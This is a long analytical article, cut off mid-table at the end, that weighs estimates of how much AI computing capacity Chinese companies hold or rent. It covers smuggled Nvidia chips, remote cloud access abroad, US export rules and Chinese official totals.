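The US government says it has charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations since the start of the second Trump administration. Some charges involve chips that never reached China. In one case, described in MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, prosecutors allege that three defendants sought millions of dollars' worth of chips to ship to China through Thailand. Epoch AI does not count attempts it knows failed.

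### 115,000 chips on paper

Epoch AI's list omits the largest quantity of restricted chips in any Chinese planning documents. In July 2025, Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* described investment approvals, tenders and company filings for 39 data centres in Xinjiang and Qinghai, in China's far west. The developers intended to install more than 115,000 H100s and H200s, which the United States then barred from sale to China. Local governments had approved the projects in the last quarter of 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*.

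About 70% of the chips were meant for one state-owned compound in Yiwu, a remote county in Xinjiang, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. That would be about 80,500 chips, or 80,500 H100e, almost exactly the central estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus. The other projects were much smaller. The energy company Nyocor, for example, planned 625 servers with about 5,000 chips, but only 250 servers were in its first phase.

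The word "secures" in the Asia Business Daily headline is wrong because officials can approve a project before anyone has ordered a chip. Naming the H100 could help a developer attract investors and customers, regardless of which chips it later installs. The Decoder notes that the project documents do not explain how the operators would obtain the chips.

US officials doubted that China had close to that many. Two senior Biden administration officials estimated that the whole country had about 25,000 restricted chips. People familiar with US investigations confirmed that China had some but did not believe that any organised network could supply more than 100,000. Bloomberg found no evidence that Chinese companies had collected 115,000 of them.

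The officials' number is hard to reconcile with the models. If it is a count as of January 2025, when they left office, it is far below Epoch AI's median estimate of 169,000 chips smuggled in 2024, and below even the lower bound of 66,000. It does fall near the lower end of CNAS's much wider interval. The officials may have counted only chips that the government had traced. They may also have had intelligence that outside researchers lack, which would be a reason to take the lower half of the published ranges more seriously.

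The doubts about a large network now look weaker, because eight months after Bloomberg's report US prosecutors described the Supermicro scheme, which by Epoch AI's conversion involved up to 80,000 chips. A supplier of that size could have supplied Yiwu. Ordinary dealers would have found it much harder, since 80,500 chips in lots of 300 would take almost 270 orders. Nvidia says that building a working data centre from unofficial parts is risky and impractical. It has a commercial interest in playing down smuggling, but ChinaTalk also questions how useful such chips are in large clusters that Nvidia won't service.

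Bloomberg confirmed that there was a construction site outside Yiwu, and a large solar power tower had gone up in the area. Xinjiang's government said it had built a data centre with 24,000 petaflops of computing power. That equals about 12,000 or 24,000 H100s, depending on the number format, but the figure doesn't show that the centre contains Nvidia chips. No later public report appears to describe the planned chips arriving at Yiwu.

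Satellite images could at least show whether the compound is big enough for 80,500 H100s. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw 56 MW, and the cooling equipment for that should be easy to see. Cottier and Bye did not name Yiwu among the sites likely to match Horinger, which suggests that Yiwu had not received the chips. But Xinjiang is not one of the eight national hubs, so they may not have looked there.

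## How much computing do Chinese companies use outside China?

Chinese companies use about a million H100e of computing capacity in other countries, according to ChinaTalk's central estimate. That is more than the 904,000 H100e ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese-designed chips. Counts of chips in China exclude this overseas capacity. If ByteDance trains a model in Johor, Malaysia, the chips it uses don't appear in satellite images of Inner Mongolia, Huawei's sales or China's imports.

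Renting also gives Chinese companies better chips than they can buy. The United States doesn't let Nvidia sell its B200 to Chinese customers, but as of May 2026 it didn't limit how many a Chinese company could rent (King 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*). One B200 has the peak speed of more than three Ascend 910Cs, so a company renting B200s abroad can match a very large site in China with far fewer chips.

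### Building, leasing and renting

Remote access can mean quite different arrangements, and some leave much more evidence than others.

| Arrangement | How it works | What outsiders can find |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated cluster | A provider fills a site, or a large part of one, for a single Chinese customer | Buildings, cooling and power; sometimes chip orders |
| Long-term lease | The customer reserves a fixed number of chips for several years | Contract values and chip numbers, if either company announces them |
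| Ordinary cloud rental | The customer pays by the hour or month for chips that many others also use | Almost nothing |

Analysts can count the chips in a dedicated cluster or a long lease much as if the customer owned them. Ordinary rentals are harder to convert into a number of chips because they change all the time. A company that rents 12,000 chips for one month a year rents an average of 1,000 over the year, and analysts could use either figure in an estimate. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing serves companies headquartered in China, and none would answer.

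### What US law allowed, and what changed in November

For years, US export controls didn't restrict renting out computers, because the Commerce Department didn't regard it as an export. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took that position on cloud computing in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

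Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes BIS guidance from May 2026 on the licence requirement for advanced chips going to companies with Chinese parents. Under this requirement, a foreign subsidiary of ByteDance couldn't freely buy B200s, but an American or Malaysian company could buy them and rent them to ByteDance.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 changed this for arrangements above its threshold of about 760 H100s or 300 B200s. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use their chips in this way. If several data centres work as one, their chips are counted together toward the threshold.

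Remote access is still legal in early December, though large new arrangements need a licence. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Under the rule, as quoted by the law firm Morrison Foerster, those that don't will "face future export restrictions". The firm considers BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements contestable.

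The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. This could matter a great deal to ByteDance, because TikTok depends on such a system. The same chips can often train a language model, so BIS would need to know what a customer is running as well as how many chips it rents.

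Data centres in the United States may be another gap, because the rule regulates exports and transfers abroad, and a chip that an American company installs in Texas has not been exported. According to *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026), the Commerce Department under both Biden and Trump has let Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware in the United States.

### The documented cases

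The biggest known project is a cluster in Johor that involves ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle. SemiAnalysis describes ByteDance as Oracle's largest customer. According to a forecast from early 2026, the two companies' largest joint cluster could reach the capacity of about 250,000 Nvidia B300s. That cluster is in Southeast Asia and is presumably the one in Johor. At 2.5 H100e per B300, its capacity would be 625,000 H100e, nearly eight times the central estimate for Huawei's campus at Horinger. The part already running could be much smaller.

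In its best-documented deal, Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). These chips amount to 37,500 H100e, almost half of Horinger's capacity, although Horinger has more than seven times as many chips. Tencent is paying $80,000 per chip. If other contracts cost about the same, each further $1 billion would pay for 12,500 B200s, or about 31,000 H100e. Analysts could use this ratio to estimate capacity when a company discloses only the value of a deal, but the estimate would be misleading if the contracts ran for different lengths of time. Carnegie found that Chinese customers in Southeast Asia typically reserve capacity for five to seven years.

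A company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor belonging to the Malaysian group YTL, according to a New York Times report cited in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). ChinaTalk mentions that ByteDance has a project with Nvidia through Aolani Cloud but gives no chip count. ChinaTalk considers the number of chips confirmed for the AI company INF Tech, so it uses a narrower range for that number in its simulation.

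The 86,000 chips that Nvidia could account for at Megaspeed's sites may also belong in this category. They would add about 190,000 H100e if they have the same mix of models as the 50,000 missing chips.

### ChinaTalk's simulation

ChinaTalk's median is 1,026,000 H100e, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. It comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which in outline works like this:

Remote capacity = (dedicated clusters + other rented capacity) × multiplier for undiscovered access

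ChinaTalk gave each known project a range of possible sizes. The Johor cluster affects the result most, followed by Tencent's and Alibaba's projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk based its ranges for capacity in American, European and other Asian data centres on tender documents and other reports. The multiplier allows for unreported arrangements.

ChinaTalk's article doesn't state the size of the multiplier, but multiplying King's count of reported rentals, about 670,000 H100e, by 1.5 would give ChinaTalk's median. That would mean journalists and researchers had found two-thirds of the capacity. For smuggling, Epoch AI assumes they have found only about a quarter. A higher share is reasonable for rentals, because renting was legal and large clusters are hard to hide, but ordinary cloud rentals could easily escape notice.

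ChinaTalk's range for remote access also looks too narrow. ChinaTalk calls remote access "the mother of all uncertainties", yet the top of that range is only three times the bottom, compared with seven times for smuggled chips. If remote access is the less certain of the two, its range should be wider.

### From 20 million chips to 9 million

King instead looked for the highest and lowest defensible figures. For the upper bound, King started with Epoch AI's estimate of all AI computing capacity sold worldwide and subtracted the capacity that Chinese companies could not be renting.

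| Step | H100e remaining |
|---|---|
| AI chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 | 20 million |
| Without sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud services | 16 million |
| Without capacity set aside for leading US AI developers | 11 million |
| After sorting through Nvidia's smaller customers | About 9 million |

The 9 million H100e is all the computing that providers could commercially rent out to anyone. Chinese companies could use all of it only if no other customers used any. King therefore treats the figure as a ceiling and thinks the true number is probably near 670,000, if the press reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's median would be about 11% of the 9 million.

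The lower bound adds up the rentals that journalists have reported, including some capacity that providers have yet to build. The Johor cluster at its forecast size would account for more than 90% of the 670,000. The lower bound could therefore exceed what Chinese companies use today, which may be why the bottom of ChinaTalk's range is lower.

ChinaTalk's median is close to King's preferred figure, but this only weakly confirms either estimate because both rely heavily on public reports about the same few companies. If those reports overstate the size of the Johor cluster, both estimates are probably too high.

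Both also date from the spring of 2026, and the market has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100e in 2026, more than all the companies in King's starting figure sold in the previous four years. Chinese companies could have rented far more computing by November without taking a larger share of the pool.

### Does distance prevent training abroad?

ChinaTalk makes a weak argument that Chinese companies probably can't use the overseas capacity for large-scale training because of latency, the delay in sending data over a long distance. If they couldn't, the capacity would be much less valuable.

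Accelerators constantly exchange results during training, and delays between them waste time. If they are all at one site in Johor, these exchanges stay within the site, and engineers in Beijing need the long-distance connection only to send data and instructions and collect the results. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a signal from Beijing could reach Johor, some 4,500 km away, and return in about 45 milliseconds. Even a delay two or three times as long would make no practical difference to a training run that lasts for weeks.

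Moving the data isn't a serious obstacle either. A training set of 20 trillion tokens (pieces of words), at about four bytes each, takes up 80 terabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second would transfer it in about 18 hours. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take less than 15 minutes to send back.

Carnegie reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train their latest large language models. Latency would be a problem if a company combined chips in Johor and Inner Mongolia in one conventional training run, but it doesn't need to do that.

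A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article suggested that Chinese rules on sending user data abroad are the bigger barrier. That is more convincing, though the reader gives no evidence of how often the rules have stopped a project. China requires a government security review before a company sends large amounts of personal data out of the country. A developer can train a model in Malaysia on public web pages, but it would have much more trouble using its Chinese customers' chat histories there. Running a finished model abroad for users in China raises the same problem, because their questions are also user data. The rules should matter less when a company like ByteDance serves its many users in other countries.

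### Making cloud providers identify their customers

King knows of no cloud provider that tells the US government how much computing it rents to Chinese companies. An executive order of October 2023 required reports on foreign use of American cloud services. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed "know your customer" rules, modelled on those for banks, which would make providers check who their customers are. The order was repealed in January 2025, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). ChinaTalk was still calling for "know your customer" rules in 2026.

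If providers had to report quantities along with names, the government could add up the reported figures instead of relying on much of ChinaTalk's simulation. ChinaTalk acknowledges the objections that this would intrude on customers' privacy and could expose providers to heavy liability. Intermediaries are also a practical difficulty. In the Johor case, a landlord that checked only its direct tenant might have recorded Speedmatrix without learning of Alibaba's involvement.

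BIS introduced limited requirements in January 2026 for chips such as the H200. Companies that want to export these chips to China must list any remote users headquartered there, and the buyers must check their own customers. These rules reveal little about how many B200s Chinese companies use in Malaysia.

The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Providers would have little reason to report a customer who pays them hundreds of millions of dollars, so the reports would be a poor basis for a count.

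The Remote Access Security Act would go further by giving the Commerce Department clear authority to require licences for remote access. The department could do so where access "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to the bill's text as quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but not the Senate, and the new one was still going through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

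Supporters such as the advocacy group FDD Action, in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), argue that the law should treat renting a restricted chip like buying one. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) warns that the bill could disrupt compliance systems that cloud companies have built over nearly twenty years on the understanding that renting out computing isn't an export. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. The department could learn from licence applications who wants to use which chips, and where, though the bill would not itself produce a count.

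The November rule may produce some of that information sooner. To keep serving ByteDance above the threshold, the operators of the Johor cluster will have to apply for a licence by mid-February. American companies that receive advanced chips in Malaysia and four other countries can avoid a separate licence requirement only if the exporters file monthly reports. A small start-up might be able to stay below the threshold by spreading its rentals over unconnected sites, but ByteDance would need more than 800 sites to replace the Johor cluster at its forecast size. These filings don't have to be made public, so the government could soon have much better figures than outside analysts.

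The rule may also reduce how much capacity there is to count. Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026) reported on 2 December that the three companies were revising their spending plans. According to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), projects that depend on Chinese demand are now at risk in Malaysia, which attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. Some of the overseas clusters in the estimates may therefore open late or with other customers.

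## Do the separate estimates add up to a credible total?

ChinaTalk's estimates for the four channels add up to about 2.8 million H100e of computing capacity for Chinese companies in the spring of 2026. About 1.8 million of that is in China, and the companies rent the rest abroad.

| Channel | Central estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
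| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Total in China | 1.8 million | 1.1 to 3.0 million |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total with remote access | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The lower total is the relevant one for judging what Chinese data centres could contain, and the higher one for judging what Chinese developers can train and run.

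The range of 1.8 to 4.8 million comes from adding up the four channels' low estimates and, separately, their high estimates, as with ChinaTalk's smuggling range. If the errors in the four channels are unrelated, a standard approximation (the square root of the sum of the squared errors) narrows the range to about 2.2 to 4.0 million. Almost all the remaining uncertainty on the high side comes from smuggling and remote access.

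Counting remotely accessed chips as smuggled would inflate the total for China but not the total that includes remote access. That would happen if the 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's sites turned out to be in Malaysia, serving Chinese customers.

Epoch AI's figures imply nearly 1.9 million H100e in China at the end of 2025, including 660,000 smuggled. ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million is close, partly because ChinaTalk took its Nvidia and Huawei counts from Epoch AI and partly because two differences cancel out. Epoch AI leaves out the smaller Chinese designers, which account for about 200,000 H100e in ChinaTalk's count, but its smuggling estimate is about 200,000 higher. Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with Epoch AI's gives about 2.0 million H100e in China, or 3.1 million with remote access.

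### Counting the work instead of the chips

A day after its count of chips, ChinaTalk published an estimate that starts from the other end. Its analyst Nick Corvino asked how much AI work China does and how many chips that work would need. Corvino and Aqib Zakaria, who had counted the chips, compared results only when both had finished, and ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate also came to 2.8 million H100e. It has five steps:

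1. Inference keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock.
2. Only about 55% of the chips deployed for inference are busy at any moment, because traffic drops at night and operators keep spare capacity for peaks. So 237,000 ÷ 0.55 = 431,000 H100e.
3. Training takes 298 million chip-hours a year, a chip-hour being one H100e running for an hour. Corvino assumes that training clusters run for four months a year at 80%, which gives 2,336 useful hours per chip. So 298 million ÷ 2,336 = 128,000 H100e.
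4. Together, inference and training need at least 558,000 H100e.
5. Only about 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment. So 558,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million H100e.

The largest single part of the inference estimate is business use, at 50,000 H100e. Corvino began with an OpenAI report that about 200 organisations each used more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. Those minimums add up to about 290 trillion tokens a year. Corvino assumes that one H100e processes 0.8 million tokens an hour, so processing them would need 41,000 H100e. Corvino then added other American providers, largely by judgement, and put Chinese business use at 40% of the US level.

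Other parts have less evidence behind them. Recommendation systems for shopping and video apps account for 30,000 H100e, and a mixed category that includes surveillance and military uses accounts for 45,000. Corvino is least confident about the mixed category.

The training estimate starts from DeepSeek's published figure of 2.788 million chip-hours for its V3 model. Corvino raised this by half, suspecting that Chinese developers understate how much computing they use, and then estimated how many projects the large companies, smaller developers and state bodies run. The total of 298 million chip-hours equals about 71 V3 training runs at the raised figure.

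The last step affects the total most. Corvino considers 10 to 30% plausible for the share of the whole fleet in use, which gives a total of 5.6 million H100e at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. ChinaTalk warns that each percentage point changes the total by about 186,000 H100e, but this is an average over the range. Near 20%, a point changes it by about 140,000, while going from 11% to 10% adds 500,000.

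### Is idle time counted twice?

Corvino's method appears to count idle time twice. Step 2 adds idle inference chips, and step 3 sizes the training clusters to allow for eight months a year without training. Step 5 then divides by the share of all chips in use, which Corvino says is low partly because training hardware sits idle between runs.

Counting only busy chips can avoid this, though the recalculation is not ChinaTalk's own. Inference keeps 237,000 H100e busy. Training takes 298 million chip-hours, which is an average of about 34,000 H100e over the 8,760 hours in a year. Together they use 271,000 H100e, or about 10% of 2.8 million. If 20% of the fleet is busy, as Corvino assumes, the fleet has about 1.4 million H100e.

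| Share of the fleet in use | ChinaTalk's calculation | Recalculated from busy chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million H100e | 2.7 million H100e |
| 20% | 2.8 million H100e | 1.4 million H100e |
| 30% | 1.9 million H100e | 0.9 million H100e |

Corvino could avoid the double counting by redefining the 20% as the share of chips that are installed and available for work, whether busy or not. But then 80% of China's capacity, or 2.2 million H100e, would be in transit, in storage or otherwise out of service. That is hard to believe, because Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025 were operating. If China also had 80% of its chips in operation, 558,000 H100e of installed capacity would imply a fleet of only 700,000.

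The close agreement between ChinaTalk's two estimates is mostly a coincidence. When idle time is counted only once, the central demand estimate is half the supply estimate, and the two match only if about 10% of the chips are busy. Corvino had acknowledged that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

Such low use would be especially odd for the chips Chinese companies rent abroad, since Tencent is paying $80,000 for access to each of its B200s. If the roughly one million H100e under remote access were busy 55% of the time, they would do the work of 564,000 H100e running continuously, twice Corvino's estimate of all Chinese demand. Either Chinese companies have much more work for their chips than Corvino estimated, or much of the overseas capacity was not yet running.

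### A test with official token counts

Chinese companies may well have more work for their chips. *2025年我国数据生产总量占全球超27%* (Liu, 2026) reports that China's national survey of data resources put token use in 2025 at 21,100 trillion. At Corvino's rate of 0.8 million tokens per chip-hour, processing those tokens would have taken 3.0 million H100e running all year. That is more than ChinaTalk's estimate of China's whole fleet, so the rate can't be right for these tokens.

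Corvino's figures for casual users imply a much faster rate. Corvino estimates that 300 million people using about 1,000 tokens each a day need only about 1,000 H100e, or one chip-hour per 12.5 million tokens. At that rate, processing the official total for 2025 would take about 193,000 H100e, fairly close to Corvino's figure for inference.

The 16-fold difference between the two rates is large but not absurd. Chips process a user's prompt much faster than they generate an answer, and small models need far less computing per token than large ones. The official total may include many prompts and calls to small models. Without knowing the mix, nobody can reliably convert the total into a number of chips.

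Daily use also rose from 100 trillion tokens at the end of 2025 to 140 trillion by March 2026, according to the Fujian provincial government (2026). Even at the faster processing rate, the March figure would require 467,000 H100e, almost twice Corvino's estimate for all inference. That would raise the recalculated fleet back to well over 2 million H100e at 20% use. The demand method therefore can't confirm whether the supply estimate is right, though it suggests that China has enough work for a fleet of that size.

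It doesn't provide a good forecast either. ChinaTalk calculated that if demand for inference grew fivefold, the fleet would need to reach about 11 million H100e by the end of 2026. The China Telecom Research Institute does expect nearly five times as many tokens in 2026 as in 2025 (Li, 2026, *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). But the highest recent estimate of Chinese capacity at the end of 2026 is less than half of 11 million H100e. Companies must be getting more tokens from each chip, or leaving fewer chips idle, than ChinaTalk assumed.

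### China's official totals

The Chinese government publishes national totals for "intelligent computing power", meaning the capacity of AI chips. It gives them in exaflops or petaflops (one exaflops is 1,000 petaflops), not in chips. The 16-bit speed of an H100 is 989.5 trillion operations per second, half its 8-bit speed, so:

H100e = total 16-bit operations per second ÷ (989.5 × 10¹²)

| Date | Official total | Number format | H100e if 16-bit |
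|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90 exaflops | Not stated | 91,000 |
| June 2025 | 788 exaflops | 16-bit | 796,000 |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 exaflops | 16-bit | 1.6 million |
| March 2026 | 1,880 exaflops | 16-bit | 1.9 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 exaflops | 16-bit | 2.2 million |
| June 2026 | 2,400 exaflops | Not stated | 2.4 million |

The total for the end of 2025, 1.59 million petaflops, is the most useful one to compare with the outside estimates. A reader asked ChinaTalk whether a speech giving that figure, on the website of the National Data Administration, the agency in charge of national data policy, changed its estimate. The reader's comment didn't mention a number format, but Gao (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, quotes the same total from the agency's annual report with the label "FP16", or 16-bit. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026),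 an English account of the report on a Chinese trade body's website, leaves the label out.

Without the precision label, a reader could easily misjudge whether the estimates agree. At 16-bit precision, the total is 1.6 million H100e, a little below ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips in China. A reader who took the same figure to be for 8-bit arithmetic would get only 0.8 million H100e, and more than half of the capacity in ChinaTalk's estimate would seem to be missing.

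The format probably also explains most of the apparent jump from 90 to 788 exaflops, almost ninefold, in the first half of 2025. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) attributes the lower figure to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology but doesn't give its format. In 16-bit arithmetic, 90 exaflops would equal about 91,000 H100e, only a quarter of what China had legally imported by then, so the figure can't be a complete 16-bit total. The ministry may have used 32-bit arithmetic, in which AI chips are much slower. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025 年）* (2025), a report by the ministry's research institute, labels the 788 exaflops as 16-bit.

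The two totals for June 2026 differ by about 10%. Xinhua (2026) reported 2,185 exaflops, up 177% in a year, which matches CAICT's earlier figure of 788 exaflops. Internet Info Agency (2026) quotes the head of the National Institute of Data Development as giving 2.4 million petaflops (2,400 exaflops), up 50.9% since the end of 2025, which matches the National Data Administration's earlier figure of 1.59 million petaflops. Since each total is consistent with an earlier one, the difference probably comes from what each body counts, not from a misprint.

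### How far can the official totals be trusted?

The official totals don't come from a complete inventory. *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (Gao, 2025) reports that at the end of December 2025, the state's monitoring platform covered 857,000 petaflops, or 54% of the national total, and could assign work to only 96,000. CGTN (2026) reported that by March 2026 the platform was connected to 1.37 million petaflops, or 73% of the total.

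For the rest, officials must rely on owners' reports or on estimates. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* is a precedent for estimating. It put the whole country's computing in 2020 at 135 exaflops, and estimated the general-purpose part from servers alone. If officials still work from sales of servers and chips, their total has some of the same weaknesses as the outside estimates. It could also be too high if some owners report Nvidia's advertised speeds with sparsity, which are double the speeds used for H100e.

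The growth in late 2025 looks too fast to come only from new chips. The total rose from 788 to 1,590 exaflops, an increase of about 810,000 H100e in six months. Outside estimates of the new chips China got in all of 2025 add up to about 1.2 million H100e: roughly 520,000 from Huawei, 480,000 smuggled, and 200,000 from H20s and the smaller Chinese designers. For new chips alone to explain the increase, two-thirds of the year's supply would have had to start running in half a year, including many smuggled chips that their owners had reason not to report. It seems more likely that the later total also covers more of the chips China already had.

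Even so, the official figures are the best check on the total for China because the government doesn't get them from Epoch AI. They make a total of 1.5 to 2 million H100e at the end of 2025 more believable, and the top of ChinaTalk's range for China, 3.0 million, less believable. They can't confirm the split between Chinese, imported and smuggled chips, and they don't cover capacity abroad.

Inner Mongolia's official total doesn't specify a number format. If the region reports in 16-bit, as the national figures do, its total is large enough to include the estimates for Horinger and VNET's campus, and equals about 15% of the higher national total for June.

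### The "dark pool" of computing

*China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (The Star, April 2026), reprinted from the South China Morning Post, suggests that China might have a vast hidden reserve of computing power. It compares the ministry's 1,882 exaflops with the combined speed of China's machines in the Top500. The ratio of 6,000 implies that the listed machines total only about 0.3 exaflops.

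The two numbers measure different kinds of arithmetic. The Top500 tests 64-bit arithmetic, which is far more demanding than the 16-bit arithmetic in the ministry's total. The article estimates that 1,882 exaflops would be 120 to 230 exaflops by the Top500's standard, which reduces the ratio from 6,000 to between 380 and 730.

The rest of the gap arises because the two figures cover different machines. The Top500 includes only machines whose owners run a test and submit the result, and China no longer submits results for its best machines. The ministry's total is the combined rated speed of AI chips across the country, including those in commercial data centres that would seldom enter a supercomputer ranking anyway.

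The same comparison would produce a "dark pool" in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, or about 14 million H100e. In 16-bit arithmetic that is about 13,900 exaflops, roughly 7,700 times the speed of El Capitan, the fastest American machine in the Top500. These companies don't enter their data centres in the ranking, though they haven't hidden them.

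The ministry's 1,882 exaflops, converted properly, is about 1.9 million H100e. That is close to the outside estimates for the same spring, so there is no unexplained reserve thousands of times larger than those estimates.

### Newer estimates for the end of 2026

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published a higher total in October 2026. It expects Chinese companies to have 4.6 million H100e by the end of the year, with 24% rented abroad and 22% smuggled, according to *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (Jeong, 2026), a Korean report based on the Wall Street Journal. Excluding the rented share leaves about 3.5 million H100e in China.

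IFP's total is consistent with the separate estimates of supply. The 54% that is neither rented nor smuggled comes to about 2.5 million H100e. ChinaTalk estimates legal imports and Chinese-designed chips at 1.4 million. Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei in 2026 adds 880,000, and the H200s that have reached the mainland add 60,000. That leaves roughly 200,000 H100e, about what the smaller Chinese designers might make in a year. But if Huawei misses its target, IFP's total will be too high as well.

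According to Jeong's headline, 46% of China's AI computing depends on Nvidia chips. This figure adds the rented and smuggled shares but leaves out the H20s and other Nvidia chips that China bought legally. Including those would raise Nvidia's share of IFP's total to about 56%. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, also puts smuggled and remotely accessed chips at almost half of the total. In ChinaTalk's earlier count, they were 52%.

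The smuggled share could be larger. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis's data show more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If that is IT power, it would support about 1.2 million H100e if all the chips were H100s and 1.8 million if all were B200s. If it also covers cooling and other losses, with a PUE of 1.4, the range is 0.9 to 1.3 million. IFP's 22% comes to about 1.0 million, and Epoch AI's median of 660,000 for the end of 2025 would grow to about 1.1 million if smuggling continued at the 2025 pace. The low end of the SemiAnalysis range is therefore compatible with the other two estimates, but the high end would add several hundred thousand H100e to the national total.

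### China's share of the world's AI computing

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). This share has fallen over time. The estimate covers chips from Huawei, Nvidia and AMD. It leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, and adding these almost triples the share.

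| What the total includes | H100e | Share of 20 million H100e worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei chips | 1.2 million | 6% |
| Also smuggled chips | 1.8 million | 9% |
| Also chips from smaller Chinese designers | 2.0 million | 10% |
| Also capacity rented abroad | 3.1 million | 15% |

The first three rows measure ownership, and the last measures access. If an American company owns a B200 in Malaysia and rents it to ByteDance, the chip counts toward both America's share of ownership and China's share of access. Combining the two kinds of share in one world total would therefore count that chip twice.

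Other published shares use different units. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China at about 11%, although it uses the same Epoch AI database that gives just over 5%. It measures the power the chips draw rather than their arithmetic speed, and Huawei's chips need more electricity for the same amount of computing. In September 2026, according to Li, Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering gave China 21% of global "computing capacity" and the United States 46%. That term usually covers ordinary servers as well as AI chips, so the figure isn't comparable with Epoch AI's.

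*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives China an older figure of 15%, which it attributes to Epoch AI, and the United States about 70%. The 15% probably comes from Epoch AI's earlier list of AI supercomputers, which covered only part of the world's capacity, while the newer 5% comes from chip sales. Comparing the two could therefore make it look as if China had lost two-thirds of its share in a year.

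The share of the world's AI computing power that China can access has probably fallen since the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e and Huawei 880,000 in 2026, which would bring the world total to at least 44 million before counting Google, Amazon and others. IFP's figure of 4.6 million H100e would then be at most 10% of the world total, or at most 8% without the rented capacity.

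The gap between the United States and China also depends on whether China's total includes computing that its companies access remotely. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares all the AI computing installed in the United States with all that Chinese companies can use. It estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, together with an end to H200 licences, would widen the gap in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. If the American total stayed the same, Chinese companies would lose half of the computing they could otherwise use.

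## What can 100,000 Chinese chips do together?

A cluster of 100,000 Ascend 910Cs could finish a very large training run in seven to fifteen weeks if it worked about as efficiently as Huawei's best reported run, which used only about 6,000 chips. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a training run on 100,000 Chinese chips. The largest that a Chinese company says it has completed used more than 50,000, probably of a weaker type than the 910C.

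Such a cluster amounts to 76,000 H100e, but how it compares with H100s depends on the measure. The chips have as much memory as 160,000 H100s and can read it as fast as 97,000. For training in the 8-bit format that DeepSeek uses, they are equivalent to only about 38,000.

### Memory and number formats

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 8-bit speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
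|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 GB | 3.3 TB/s |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| Ascend 910C | 752 | About 1,500, integers only | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
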